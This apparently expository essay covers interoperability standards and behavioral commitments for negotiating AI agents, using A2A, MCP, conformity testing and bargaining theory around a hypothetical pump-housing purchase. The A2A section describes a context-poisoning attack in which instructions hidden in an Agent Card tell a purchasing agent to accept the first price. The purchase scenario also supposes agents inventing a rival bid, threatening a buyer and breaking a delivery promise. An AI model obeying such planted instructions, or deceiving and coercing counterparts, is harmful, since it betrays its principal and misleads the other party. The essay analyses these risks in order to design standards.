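# Standards for how AI agents exchange messages and standards for how they treat each other

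## Agents from different developers, and what a standard is

An AI agent is a software system that acts for a person or a firm, its principal, without asking for instructions at every step. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, traces the idea to the 1990s, when Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings defined an intelligent agent as a computing system that acts flexibly and autonomously in its environment to meet its design objectives. Most new agents run on large language models, and firms have begun to have them interact with agents that other companies built.

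Two kinds of rule can govern those dealings. An interoperability format sets the form and order of messages, including how an agent advertises what it can do and how it writes an offer. A behavioral commitment limits what an agent may do to its counterpart, the agent on the other side, for example by prohibiting threats or restricting how it may retaliate. The widely used agent protocols, including A2A and MCP, are interoperability formats and leave bargaining conduct to whoever builds or instructs the agent.

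### One purchase

A manufacturer needs 1,000 pump housings, and its purchasing agent opens talks with a supplier's sales agent. Different companies built the two agents, and neither company has seen the other's code. The agents have to agree on a price and a delivery date. For delivery in four weeks, the manufacturer would pay at most $100 a housing, because another supplier offers them at that price. The supplier would take no less than $80, which another customer will pay. Delivery in two weeks would be worth another $6 a housing to the manufacturer and would cost the supplier $2 a housing in overtime. A good pair of negotiators would therefore choose the earlier date and a price between $82 and $106. Neither agent knows the other side's figures.

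Purchases like this are already partly automated. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). Liang and Xu also ran 9,840 negotiations between language-model buyers and sellers. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) covers consumer purchases, with agents haggling over real retail products.

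Before the agents can exchange offers, their developers must agree on a few practical details. The purchasing agent needs an address for the sales agent. Both agents need the same message format, which specifies the field for the price, the currency, and whether the price covers one housing or the whole order. Liang and Xu found four contracts in which GPT-4o-mini, one of the weaker models, had put a unit price in the field for the total payment. On the pump order, that mistake would make the total wrong by a factor of 1,000. The sales agent also needs proof that it is dealing with the manufacturer's agent and that this agent has authority to buy. How agents should prove their identity is not yet settled. In late October, Booth (2026) at NIST, the US government's standards institute, was still setting out design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

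Researchers faced the problem of how agents communicate long before language models. According to Botti, a US defense research program concluded around 1990 that agents need shared languages at three levels: syntax for writing knowledge down, semantics for what the terms mean, and pragmatics for how agents exchange and handle messages. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents began issuing communication standards in 1996 so that agents from different developers could work together.

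Suppose all of that works, and every message arrives, parses and comes from the right sender. The purchase can still go badly:

- The purchasing agent cites a rival bid of $85 that does not exist.
- The sales agent threatens to cut off spare parts for machines the manufacturer already owns unless it gets $98.
- Both hold out until the factory has had to buy elsewhere.
- They agree on two weeks, a better-paying customer turns up, and the supplier delivers in six.

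A well-formed message can carry any of these moves. Botti, describing earlier research on negotiating agents, writes that a party to an agreement can still choose whether to keep its promises.

How often such things happen is less clear. In Liang and Xu's tests of models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, the agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the surplus, the total gain that the best possible contract would create. They took 2.98 rounds on average, where theory predicts 1.25. When the researchers penalized delay, the agents kept 66.2% of the surplus, against 96.4% for the theoretical benchmark. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to reject them, while the strongest models never did. These results measure competence and give no rate for bluffs, threats or broken promises,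 and better bargaining skill may well make some of those more likely.

### Strategy, disagreement point, equilibrium

A rule of conduct has to apply to something more definite than "behavior", and game theory supplies the terms.

A strategy is a full plan of what an agent does after every possible history of the interaction. Part of a purchasing agent's strategy might be to open at $84, go up a dollar whenever the sales agent comes down a dollar, and walk away after round eight. A complete strategy would also cover what it does after a threat, or after the sales agent raises its price during talks. A language-model agent's strategy is whatever the model and its prompt would together produce in each situation, and nobody writes it out in full. The output usually involves some randomness, so the same history can lead to different replies.

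An agent's model and its prompt both matter a good deal. When Liang and Xu gave different companies' models comparable prompts and had each model bargain with a copy of itself, the buyer's share of the gains averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. The prompt had an even stronger effect: a number in it that told each agent how much to mind delay accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment could explain. A principal can therefore change its agent's strategy substantially without changing the model, and anyone hoping to certify an agent will have to take that into account.

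The disagreement point is what each party gets if talks fail. Here, the manufacturer would buy elsewhere at $100 and the supplier would sell elsewhere at $80. Liang and Xu set it to zero for both sides so that their results don't depend on how credible threats to walk away are. In real procurement, each side has its own alternatives and often hides them. Much of the conduct that people object to misrepresents or changes these alternatives. The invented rival bid misstates the purchasing agent's own alternative, and the threat over spare parts is an attempt to worsen the counterpart's.

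An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, such that no party can gain by changing its own while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium is easier to see if delivery is fixed at four weeks and the negotiation is reduced to a single sealed exchange. The purchasing agent writes down a ceiling *c*, the sales agent writes down a price *p*, and the deal closes at *p* if *p* is no higher than *c*. The manufacturer then gains 100 − *p* dollars per housing and the supplier gains *p* − 80. If *p* is above *c*, the outcome is the disagreement point, and neither company gains anything.

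Suppose the purchasing agent's ceiling and the sales agent's price are both $93, so the manufacturer gains $7 and the supplier gains $13. The purchasing agent would lose the deal if it lowered its ceiling and would save nothing by raising it. The sales agent would lose the deal if it raised its price and would earn less by lowering it. So $93 is an equilibrium, and by the same reasoning so is every other price from $80 to $100. The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which of these prices the agents will reach, and the problem of settling on one is called equilibrium selection. Having no deal can also be an equilibrium, for example when the ceiling is $70 and the price is $110, because neither agent can then secure a deal by changing only its own figure without trading at a loss.

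The purchase is a mixed-motive game. Both parties gain from agreeing, but they want different agreements, and each may be tempted to cheat on the one they reach. Choosing a message format is closer to a coordination game, in which each side mainly wants to match the other. Once the price is fixed, delivery and payment can look more like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating, no matter what the other does.

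### What a standard is and who writes it

Under the common definition, which the International Trade Centre gives in *International standards*, a standard is a document meant for repeated use that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for "activities or their results". Its drafters have to reach consensus, and a recognized body has to approve the text. "Activities" is broad enough to include conduct. Büthe and Mattli's *Standards for global markets* (2010) likewise describes standards as prescribing the behavior or characteristics of people or objects, and its examples include labor rights, bank capital and accounting as well as screw threads.

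The need for standards is clearest where they are missing. Büthe and Mattli recount that when fire destroyed much of Baltimore in the early twentieth century, crews came from as far away as New York, but many stood idle because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. NIST raised a similar concern when it launched its agent program in early 2026, warning of "a fragmented ecosystem" if agents could not work with one another and with digital resources.

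Formal standards bodies do the best-known work. Two of them, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), accounted for about 80% of international product standards when Büthe and Mattli wrote. Experts draft a standard in committee, and it then goes through several stages of consensus-seeking before a supermajority vote to adopt it. The code of good practice in the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* normally requires standards bodies that have accepted it to allow at least 60 days for comments on a draft. Where appropriate, their standards should specify a product's performance rather than its design.

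In other cases, someone writes the standard first and others adopt it later, if at all. A dominant firm can publish a specification that wins in the market, as Microsoft did with Windows. So can a consortium, a group of firms that write a specification together. *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that AI competitors are jointly drafting agent protocols. A government agency with sole authority over an issue can write a standard and impose it. Where several agencies compete, the standard written by the one that controls access to the most desirable market may spread abroad. The US government has so far taken a lighter role in standards for agents. Under its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST hosts meetings, drafts voluntary guidelines and funds research on identity, but leaves industry to lead the standards.

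Manufacturers and their business customers tend to dominate standards committees, and, as Büthe and Mattli note, non-commercial interests are usually under-represented. A result from Liang and Xu suggests that this matters even for message formats, because a committee that decides whether an offer may include a written message can shift money between buyers and sellers, perhaps without noticing. When they removed free text and let agents exchange only numbers, the buyer's share for one OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while results for Google's two stronger models shifted toward the seller.

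### From a text to a sanction

A short standard for the pump purchase could read: *every offer shall state an expiry time, and the agent shall honor the offer until then.* Publishing the standard doesn't ensure that agents comply, so someone has to check them against it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) provides the vocabulary for such checks.

Conformity assessment is the demonstration that an object, such as a product, process, organization or claim, fulfils specified requirements. The assessor gathers evidence by testing, which determines characteristics according to a set procedure, by inspection, which can rest on professional judgment, or by audit. If a review of the evidence leads to a favorable decision, the assessor issues a statement of conformity. This statement is a declaration if the supplier makes it about its own sales agent, and certification if a body independent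 of the supplier and its customers makes it. The manufacturer, as an interested user, could also test the sales agent before buying. Accreditation checks whether the certifying body is competent and impartial.

ISO/IEC also distinguish verification, which confirms a claim about past events, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An auditor with complete logs could verify that the sales agent honored its offers last month, but could confirm only that a claim about next month is plausible, as could anyone else.

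Certification is followed by surveillance, which repeats the checks to keep the statement of conformity valid. If the agent stops conforming, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the statement. The certifier can do little more than that, because the statement itself carries no contractual or legal guarantee. Harsher sanctions have to come from others, such as a marketplace that excludes the supplier, a court that awards damages for breach of contract, or a regulator that imposes a fine.

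This is also why "voluntary" and "mandatory" describe the authority behind a text rather than its wording. A consortium publishes the expiry rule, and any firm may ignore it. A large marketplace then writes the rule into its terms of access, and suppliers that want to sell there must follow it under contract. Later a regulator cites the document in a regulation, and the rule becomes law. *Standards, Metrology, & Conformity Assessment* (Standards Alliance, 2022) describes this route for product standards generally. The wording stays the same throughout, including the "shall", which at first bound only firms that chose to claim conformity.

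The WTO agreement defines a "standard" as voluntary and calls a mandatory document a "technical regulation", but a note in the agreement says that under the older ISO/IEC vocabulary a standard may be either. Whether a document is mandatory doesn't depend on whether a government wrote it. NIST is a government body that writes voluntary guidelines, while the WTO text allows for private bodies with legal power to enforce a technical regulation. A standard without legal force can still put foreign companies at a disadvantage. Büthe and Mattli report that in 1986 a Japanese consumer safety association made its safety seal for skis depend on design specifications that no foreign manufacturer met, ostensibly because Japanese snow was different. A seal for well-behaved agents could be used against foreign developers in the same way.

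The expiry rule combines a message format with a commitment. A tester can check the format by reading a single offer, but whether the sales agent keeps the commitment depends on what it does later, perhaps when someone else bids more for the same housings. Can a body suited to writing message formats also specify conduct like that, test agents for it and certify them? For each of these tasks, is it enough to publish a document, or must somebody control access to a market, enforce a contract or make law?

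## What current agent protocols fix and what they leave open

Under the expiry rule for the pump purchase, the sales agent can state an expiry time and still bargain honestly, bluff or threaten. But if it honors the offer, it can't drop the manufacturer for a higher bidder before that time.

This suggests a test. A rule is an interoperability format if an agent can obey it while following any strategy toward its counterpart. If the rule prevents even one strategy, it is at least partly a behavioral commitment.

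The test only works if "strategy" refers to moves that matter to the counterpart, such as making an offer, claiming to have a rival bid, threatening, promising, accepting or walking away. If it referred to individual characters, every rule would restrict strategy, because every rule forbids at least unreadable messages. An encoding is any way of turning moves into messages. A message rule is a format if at least one encoding satisfies it and can express every move after every possible history. An agent can then follow any strategy and still comply with the rule by using that encoding.

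By this definition, a channel that carries only numbers is not a pure format, because the sales agent could not use it to express its threat over spare parts. A format can also pass the test without being neutral. If every message must carry a signature, all threats remain possible, but the victim can more easily prove who sent them.

### One purchase through A2A

A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol for messages between agents built by different companies. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). Version 1.0 dates from March 2026. *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) reports that the project has since joined the Agentic AI Foundation and that more than 150 organizations back it.

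In A2A, the agent that asks for work is the client and the agent that does it is the server. Here the purchasing agent is the client and the sales agent is the server.

The purchasing agent starts by fetching the sales agent's Agent Card, a file in JSON (a text format made of named fields). The card's standard location is `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on the supplier's domain, so the manufacturer only needs to know the domain name. The card lists the sales agent's name, version and skills, the kinds of data it accepts, how to authenticate, and where to send messages.

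Those addresses come in an ordered list of interfaces, each combining an address, a protocol version and a binding (a way of carrying A2A messages over the network). The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines three bindings (JSON-RPC, gRPC, and plain HTTP with JSON), and a client must use the first entry it supports. If the supplier lists gRPC and then plain HTTP, and the purchasing agent supports only plain HTTP, the purchasing agent skips the gRPC entry. An agent has to offer the same functions over every binding it lists, so the choice of binding shouldn't affect the negotiation.

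Next, the purchasing agent sends a message asking for a quote on 1,000 housings. The message needs an ID, the sender's role and at least one part, which can hold text, a file, a link to a file or any JSON value. The request also carries a version number. The sales agent may answer a simple question directly, but for a purchase it would probably open a task, which has its own ID and moves through a set of states. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data types, lists nine:

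| State | Meaning | Example in the pump purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The server has acknowledged the task | The sales agent has received the request |
| Working | The agent is processing the task | It checks stock and overtime costs |
| Input required | The agent needs something more from the client | It has made an offer and awaits a reply |
| Authentication required | The agent needs authentication to go on | It needs access to the factory's delivery calendar |
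| Completed | The task finished successfully | It has issued an order confirmation |
| Failed | The task ended with an error | Its pricing system crashed |
| Canceled | The task stopped before completion | The manufacturer withdrew the request |
| Rejected | The agent decided not to perform the task | The supplier will not sell |
| Unspecified | The state is unknown | None: it exists because the data format needs a zero value |

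The agents can use the input-required state to haggle. The sales agent attaches its price to a status update, the purchasing agent replies with the same task ID, and the sales agent resumes the task. They can repeat this for any number of rounds. If they agree, the sales agent marks the task completed and delivers the order confirmation as an artifact, A2A's name for a task's output. The completed, failed, canceled and rejected states are final.

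The A2A Protocol specification defines nine named errors for invalid requests, each with a fixed code for each binding. If the purchasing agent tries to reopen the price by messaging a completed task, the specification requires the sales agent to return `UnsupportedOperationError`. Trying to cancel the completed task produces `TaskNotCancelableError`, and using an invented task ID produces `TaskNotFoundError`. If the client asks for a version of A2A that the server doesn't support, it gets `VersionNotSupportedError`.

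"Illegal" here means out of order or unsupported. A purchasing agent that wants to reopen the price can still do so by starting a new task in the same conversation. The rules about order therefore pass the format test, as do the rules about fields.

### A fair offer and an extortionate one

Suppose the sales agent replies, "1,000 housings in two weeks at $94 each. This offer stands until Friday." The price is midway between the two companies' limits for two-week delivery, $82 and $106, so each side would gain $12 per housing.

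Now suppose the supplier's agent replies: "1,000 housings in two weeks at $130 each. If you refuse, we stop selling you spare parts for the machines you own." That price is $24 more per housing than the delivery is worth to the manufacturer, which can buy elsewhere. Accepting would therefore leave the manufacturer $24,000 worse off than if the two agents had never met. But if losing the spare parts would cost it $50,000, giving in is cheaper.

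Both replies are valid A2A messages with one text part, so a program that checks messages against the specification will accept either. The sales agent can attach either one to the same input-required state, and if the purchasing agent agrees, the task ends as completed. A2A has no error for extortion, and adding one would make that part of the protocol a behavioral commitment.

Replacing free text with structured data would do little to change this. A2A defines no field for a unit price, a currency or an expiry time. A data part holds whatever JSON the two developers have agreed on, so writing a unit price where the total belongs would not cause an error in A2A.

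The protocol also allows agents to break promises. Under Google Cloud's definition, an agent may reject a task when it first arrives or later, once the agent decides it "can't or won't proceed". Suppose the supplier has agreed to deliver in two weeks and keeps the task open until the goods ship. If a better-paying customer turns up, the protocol lets the sales agent move the task to rejected, whatever it promised. If the supplier instead marked the task completed when it confirmed the order, a late delivery would fall entirely outside A2A.

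The manufacturer also cannot count on A2A for a record of what the sales agent told it. The specification warns that messages are not a reliable way to deliver critical information, and it lets the server decide which ones to keep in the task's history. A sales agent could make its threat in a status message and then leave that message out of the history. The purchasing agent can keep its own log, but the two companies may then hold different records of the same negotiation.

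A few of A2A's rules fail the format test because they limit conduct. Agents must comply with applicable data protection law, which rules out any strategy that depends on misusing the counterpart's personal data. They should also limit how many requests they accept, to prevent abuse. A minor honesty rule requires each interface on the card to give its address and binding accurately. None of these rules restricts what an agent may demand, threaten or promise in a negotiation. The honesty rule does show that a limit on conduct can be very easy to test, since a tester only has to connect to the address.

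### What A2A leaves out

A2A treats the other agent as opaque. As Ghumare explains, a client sees a card, a task ID and the states the task passes through, but not the other agent's model, memory, tools or plans.

This opacity makes commercial sense because the manufacturer doesn't want the supplier to learn that it would pay $100, and neither company wants to hand over its software. But it also hides the agent's strategy, so the purchasing agent cannot tell from the messages alone whether $94 was the supplier's idea of a fair split or the highest price it expected to get.

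The skills on an Agent Card have no formal meaning. A skill consists of an ID, a name, a description and some tags, with optional examples, and Google Cloud calls it "largely a descriptive concept". Two suppliers could both advertise "contract negotiation" even if one's agent quotes from a price list and the other's haggles. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare notes that matching a task to an agent still requires a call to a language model or a developer-written routing table. A supplier could also list "fair negotiation" as a skill, and A2A would give clients no way to hold the supplier to it.

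A hostile supplier can use its card to attack a client. The card's descriptions and examples often go into the client's language model as part of the prompt, so the supplier could hide instructions there, such as one telling the purchasing agent to accept the first price. Ghumare reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks has described this attack, called context poisoning. A card could contain such instructions and still satisfy every rule about fields and types.

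A supplier may digitally sign its card. A client that checks the signature can tell whether anyone altered the card after signing and whether it comes from the holder of a particular key. The manufacturer still has to decide whether to trust the supplier.

A2A also has no standard registry of agents. Clients can check the fixed path on a domain they already know, search one of several catalogs, or use a manually configured address. A supplier therefore needs nobody's permission to publish a card, but no single operator can remove a supplier whose agent makes threats.

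A2A leaves payment to a separate protocol. Google Cloud and PayPal are working on payment authorization that runs alongside A2A, according to Ghumare. An A2A task can therefore reach the completed state before the buyer pays, and A2A provides no remedy if the buyer never does.

The most likely way to add a rule of conduct to A2A is through an extension. Anyone can write one and give it a unique address, and an agent can mark it as required on its card. According to Google Cloud's reference, the client must then "understand and comply with the extension's requirements". A supplier could write a "no threats" extension and require it of every buyer. The purchasing agent would declare support by putting the extension's address in a request header, and the sales agent would return an error without it.

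The server can automatically check only whether an agent declares the extension. A purchasing agent that declares it and then makes a threat would still pass, because its header is correct. The extension would give both companies a shared text to cite, which could matter in a dispute, but someone outside the protocol would still have to judge whether a message was a threat.

### MCP and access to tools

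The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardizes how an agent connects to external tools and data. The purchasing agent might use it to check the factory's stock, look up other suppliers' quotes and file the finished order. For each task, the agent sends a request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. To look up quotes, for example, it might call a tool named `find_quotes` with the housing's part number.

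Under the MCP specification dated July 28, 2026, every request carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can handle it without information from earlier requests. Previously, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, the client first sent an initialization request, and the server could respond with a session ID that the client had to include in every later request. If a later request reached a copy of the server that didn't recognize the session, it failed. The new version also moves optional functions, such as long-running tasks, out of the core and into extensions with their own version numbers.

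MCP's tool calls easily pass the format test. Suppose `find_quotes` returns a rival price of $100. The purchasing agent can tell the supplier the truth, keep quiet, or claim that the rival offered $85. MCP covers the lookup but not the later A2A message in which the agent would lie. MCP also no longer keeps sessions, so a tool server would need its own records to treat a client according to its past conduct.

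In practice, MCP and A2A overlap more than this division suggests. A supplier could offer its whole sales agent as an MCP tool and return a price quote as the tool's result. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, found companies publishing A2A cards that direct clients to MCP servers. These companies seem to want a standard way to advertise what they offer, whether or not they use the rest of A2A.

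### How developers check conformity

Developers have several tools for checking an agent against A2A, and Ghumare describes two of them. The A2A Inspector is a web page that connects to an agent and shows the raw messages next to a validation report. The Integration Testing Kit tests whether the project's own software libraries for six programming languages work with one another.

The Technology Compatibility Kit is the official test suite for people who write such libraries. It covers all three bindings and sorts results into four tiers, from non-compliant to full-featured. This description comes from the documentation of a2a-compliance, an independent checker for companies that run agents (Ecosyste.ms, 2026). A developer gives the checker an agent's address and gets a grade within seconds.

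A typical check sends a request for which the specification defines the correct response. The tester might send broken JSON, which should produce error −32700, or try to cancel a completed task, which should produce −32002. The test takes little effort because a program can compare the actual response with the specified one. The tester doesn't need to know the supplier's costs, the agent's prompt or what a fair price would be.

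These checks are also repeatable, because ordinary code usually handles the protocol's fields and errors even when a language model writes the text of the offer. The same request should therefore produce the same error each time. The sales agent also has little to gain from behaving well only during the test, because it would lose orders if it sent customers unreadable messages. Any counterpart can run the same check, so a manufacturer has less need to rely on a third party's certificate.

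Some checks go a little further and catch false claims. If a card advertises streaming (live updates while a task runs), the independent checker treats streaming as mandatory and tests it. The same approach doesn't work for a claim that an agent never bluffs, because there is no function for the checker to try.

An agent that passes all these checks has given the specified answers to the tester's requests under one version of the protocol. The checks cover the agent's card, messages, errors and basic security, so the extortionate sales agent could earn the top grade, as could one that lies about its stock or never keeps a delivery date.

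Not all providers conform to the protocol, even though conformity is easy to check. In July 2026, Lane looked for Agent Cards on hosts from a large catalog of companies that offer APIs. 20,185 hosts answered, but only 65 providers served a card, and 15 of those still used the old file path, where a version 1.0 client wouldn't look. The search would miss agents that companies keep behind a login or list only in private catalogs, so it is a poor measure of total A2A use.

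Lane also reports that only 10 of the 65 cards passed every structural check, but that number is probably too low because the checks counted the `supportedInterfaces` field as a mistake, even though version 1.0 requires it. Anyone can settle this by looking up the field name in the specification. The more reliable findings are that 12 cards did not give their skills as a list and one had no name. Lane attributes the errors to a specification that changed quickly and to developers who had no validator in their publishing process.

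The first official MCP certificate is for people, not agents. Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Launches MCPA Certification to Validate MCP Expertise*, from September 2026, announces the credential, called Model Context Protocol Associate. Candidates take a 120-minute supervised multiple-choice exam on how MCP works, with 24% of it on security and governance. Passing shows that an engineer knows the protocol, but the exam doesn't test the agents that engineer later builds. A buyer who sees the credential on a supplier's website therefore learns nothing about how the supplier's agent bargains.

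## Commitments about bargaining, threats and reciprocity

A behavioral commitment limits the strategies an agent may follow. If *S* is the set of all strategies the sales agent could follow in the pump negotiation, the commitment allows only a smaller subset *P*, and the agent complies as long as its strategy is in *P*.

A strategy covers every possible history, so the commitment does too. A sales agent that would make a threat only if a buyer offered less than $83 breaks a no-threat rule even if no buyer ever offers that little.

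Commitments about bargaining come in four kinds. For the pump purchase they might read:

- A ban on an act: *the sales agent shall not threaten to withhold spare parts.*
- A rule for dividing gains: *the agents shall settle on the price that gives both companies the same gain.*
- A conditional commitment: *the purchasing agent shall pay on delivery if the sales agent is bound to deliver on time.*
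- A change to what is at stake if talks fail: *a company whose threat does not work shall carry out a harmless substitute instead.*

Banning an act rules out every strategy that would perform it after any history and allows all the others. A ban on threats needs a careful definition of a threat, but even a perfectly drafted ban doesn't determine the price, so the sales agent can still ask for $105 and refuse to go lower.

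A ban can benefit the party it binds. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a contract negotiation in which, whatever Bob does, Alice, a lawyer, gains by hiding loopholes in the fine print. Bob therefore insists on a simple contract, which leaves them both less flexibility. If Alice can credibly rule out loopholes, Bob has no reason to insist on a simple contract, and in the paper's example each of them ends up one point better off, whatever demands they make. Anyone can later read the contract to check whether Alice kept her promise.

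The ban on the spare-parts threat is less attractive to the supplier, which gives up leverage and gains nothing unless buyers would otherwise avoid a supplier that could make such a threat.

### Two fair prices

If each company values every dollar equally, dividing the gains in the pump purchase is easy, since a price of $94 splits the $24 gain per housing evenly. But suppose the manufacturer cares most about its first few dollars of savings, so that a share *s* of the $24 is worth √*s* to it. The supplier still values every dollar equally, so its share is worth 1 − *s* to it. If *u*₁ is the manufacturer's utility and *u*₂ the supplier's, the best deals lie on the curve *u*₂ = 1 − *u*₁², and both get 0 if talks fail.

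The Nash solution, from 1950, maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. Here the product is *u*₁(1 − *u*₁²), which peaks where 1 − 3*u*₁² = 0. The manufacturer gets about 0.577 and the supplier about 0.667.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, gives each party the same fraction of its best possible utility. That maximum is 1 for both companies, so their utilities must be equal. Solving *u*₁ = 1 − *u*₁² gives each company about 0.618.

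The Nash price is $98 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky price is $96.83. If each agent insists on the solution that favors its own principal, the purchasing agent demands 0.618 and the sales agent demands 0.667. But if the manufacturer gets 0.618, at most 0.618 is left for the supplier, so the demands are incompatible and both companies get nothing. They lose gains of $24,000 over a difference of $1,167 on the whole order, although each agent followed a recognized rule of fairness.

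Bargaining theory doesn't settle whether the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution should give way, and a standards committee could reasonably prefer either. Both always choose an efficient deal and treat the parties alike. Under the Nash solution, removing an unchosen option never changes the result, but adding better options can leave someone worse off. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the opposite strength and weakness.

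Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, compare these solutions with two other common rules. Applied to the pump purchase, the four rules give these prices:

| Rule | What it does | Utilities (manufacturer, supplier) | Price | Price if the manufacturer's utility counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Maximizes the product of gains | 0.577, 0.667 | $98.00 | $98.00 |
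| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equalizes each party's fraction of its best outcome | 0.618, 0.618 | $96.83 | $96.83 |
| Egalitarian | Maximizes the smaller gain | 0.618, 0.618 | $96.83 | $101.88 |
| Utilitarian | Maximizes the total | 0.500, 0.750 | $100.00 | $82.00 |

The last column matters because utility has no natural unit. Under the utilitarian rule, a purchasing agent could lower the price to $82 just by doubling the scale on which it reports its utilities. Rescaling doesn't change the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, but both depend on the disagreement point, so an invented rival bid would shift the "fair" price under either.

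### Agents trained on different norms

Stastny and colleagues tested whether learning agents run into the same trouble. They had in mind companies that train their negotiating systems separately and don't coordinate before the systems meet. They used four games:

- In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat.
- In the Coin Game, two players collect colored coins on a grid. A player earns 1 for any coin and loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of its color.
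- In an iterated, lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky, players gain only by choosing the same concert. Bach pays them 4 and 1, and Stravinsky pays 2 each.
- In the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, the players must collect some coins together, and these coins benefit one player more. Each of the other coins can go to only one of the players.

The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game each have one obvious way to cooperate, but Bach or Stravinsky and the bargaining version of the Coin Game each have several. In Bach or Stravinsky, Bach gives the larger total, Stravinsky gives the more equal split, and tossing a fair coin between them maximizes the Nash product. In the bargaining version of the Coin Game, the players earn the most in total if they take only shared coins, but it is fairer to let the less favored player occasionally take one of the other coins.

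The researchers trained agents with two methods. In the first, LOLA, each agent accounts for how its counterpart learns. In the second, a learned form of tit-for-tat, the agent learns to cooperate in the way that maximizes a chosen measure of welfare, and it punishes a counterpart that departs from this.

Agents trained separately usually cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game. In the two bargaining games, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if they shared a welfare measure with their partner, and much worse if they didn't. The tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

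In the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, cooperation can nearly collapse when two agents follow different norms. A score of 0 means cooperation collapsed, and 1 is the best result under either of the two norms tested. Two agents that both maximized total reward scored 0.82, and two that both penalized inequality scored 0.95. When the first player maximized the total and the second penalized inequality, the score was 0.12. With the roles reversed it was 0.92, presumably because the shared coins favor only one of the players, so whether the norms clash depends on which player holds which.

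Stastny and colleagues then built an agent that accepts a set of norms. If its counterpart seems to follow a different norm from that set, the agent chooses again from the set, and it punishes only what it still considers cheating. Making the first player adaptable in this way raised the score from 0.12 to 0.91. Making only the second player adaptable raised it to 0.69.

A stubborn counterpart can exploit a flexible agent. A purchasing agent that accepts either $96.83 or $98 will pay $98 to a sales agent that accepts only $98. Paying the extra $1,167 is much better than losing the deal, but it rewards the supplier for being stubborn, and if both sides hold out for that reward, they will again get nothing.

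Stastny and colleagues also prove a limit on what two agents can get when they follow different norms, each of which would be an equilibrium if both followed it. Neither agent can get more than the lower of its payoffs under the two norms. In the pump purchase, this limits the manufacturer to 0.577 and the supplier to 0.618. An agent that does better than this against a range of norms is no longer playing an equilibrium strategy, so others can exploit it. The agents in the experiments also knew each other's rewards exactly, which real negotiators do not.

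A standard could remove this kind of disagreement by naming one division rule for everyone, but the committee writing it would have to settle the same conflict of interest that kept the agents from agreeing.

### Cooperating only with agents bound to cooperate

Suppose the agents have agreed on a price, and each company can now keep its side of the deal or cheat. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a prisoner's dilemma that fits this stage. Each company gets 3 if both keep the deal and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company gets more by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat.

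A conditional commitment can change that if each side can see the other's commitment. In the extreme case, each company submits a program that reads the other program's code and then acts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines a program equilibrium as a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

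The simplest cooperative program keeps the deal if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise cheats. If both companies submit it, both get 3. A company that switches to any other program gets at most 1, because its counterpart then cheats. But two companies that intend to cooperate can still fail. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even adding a comment to one copy of the code makes the other program cheat. A standards body could publish one program for everyone to use, but cooperation would stop if one company updated to a new version before the other.

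Researchers have therefore designed programs that respond to what the counterpart will do instead of how its code is written. One, called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches for a mathematical proof that the counterpart will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one.

Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other, even though each waits for proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. Here, S is the statement that DUPOC cooperates with its copy. A proof of S would make DUPOC cooperate, which would make S true. The proof system can prove this implication, so it can also prove S. Both programs find the proof and cooperate. This also works when the programs search only for proofs up to a fixed length, provided the limit is high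 enough.

Another program, the ε-grounded Fair Bot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its counterpart's program and copies the result. The chance of cooperating outright keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

Oesterheld shows that this program and DUPOC cooperate with each other, although they work quite differently. He also finds that a Fair Bot and PrudentBot can fail to cooperate. PrudentBot is designed to avoid cooperating with programs that cooperate with everyone, so it requires proof that its counterpart would punish a pure defector with at least some probability θ. A Fair Bot with ε = 0.05 punishes a defector only 95% of the time. If θ is 0.99, PrudentBot defects, and the Fair Bot then defects 95% of the time. Each program would cooperate with a copy of itself, and lowering either θ or ε enough would let them cooperate with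 each other.

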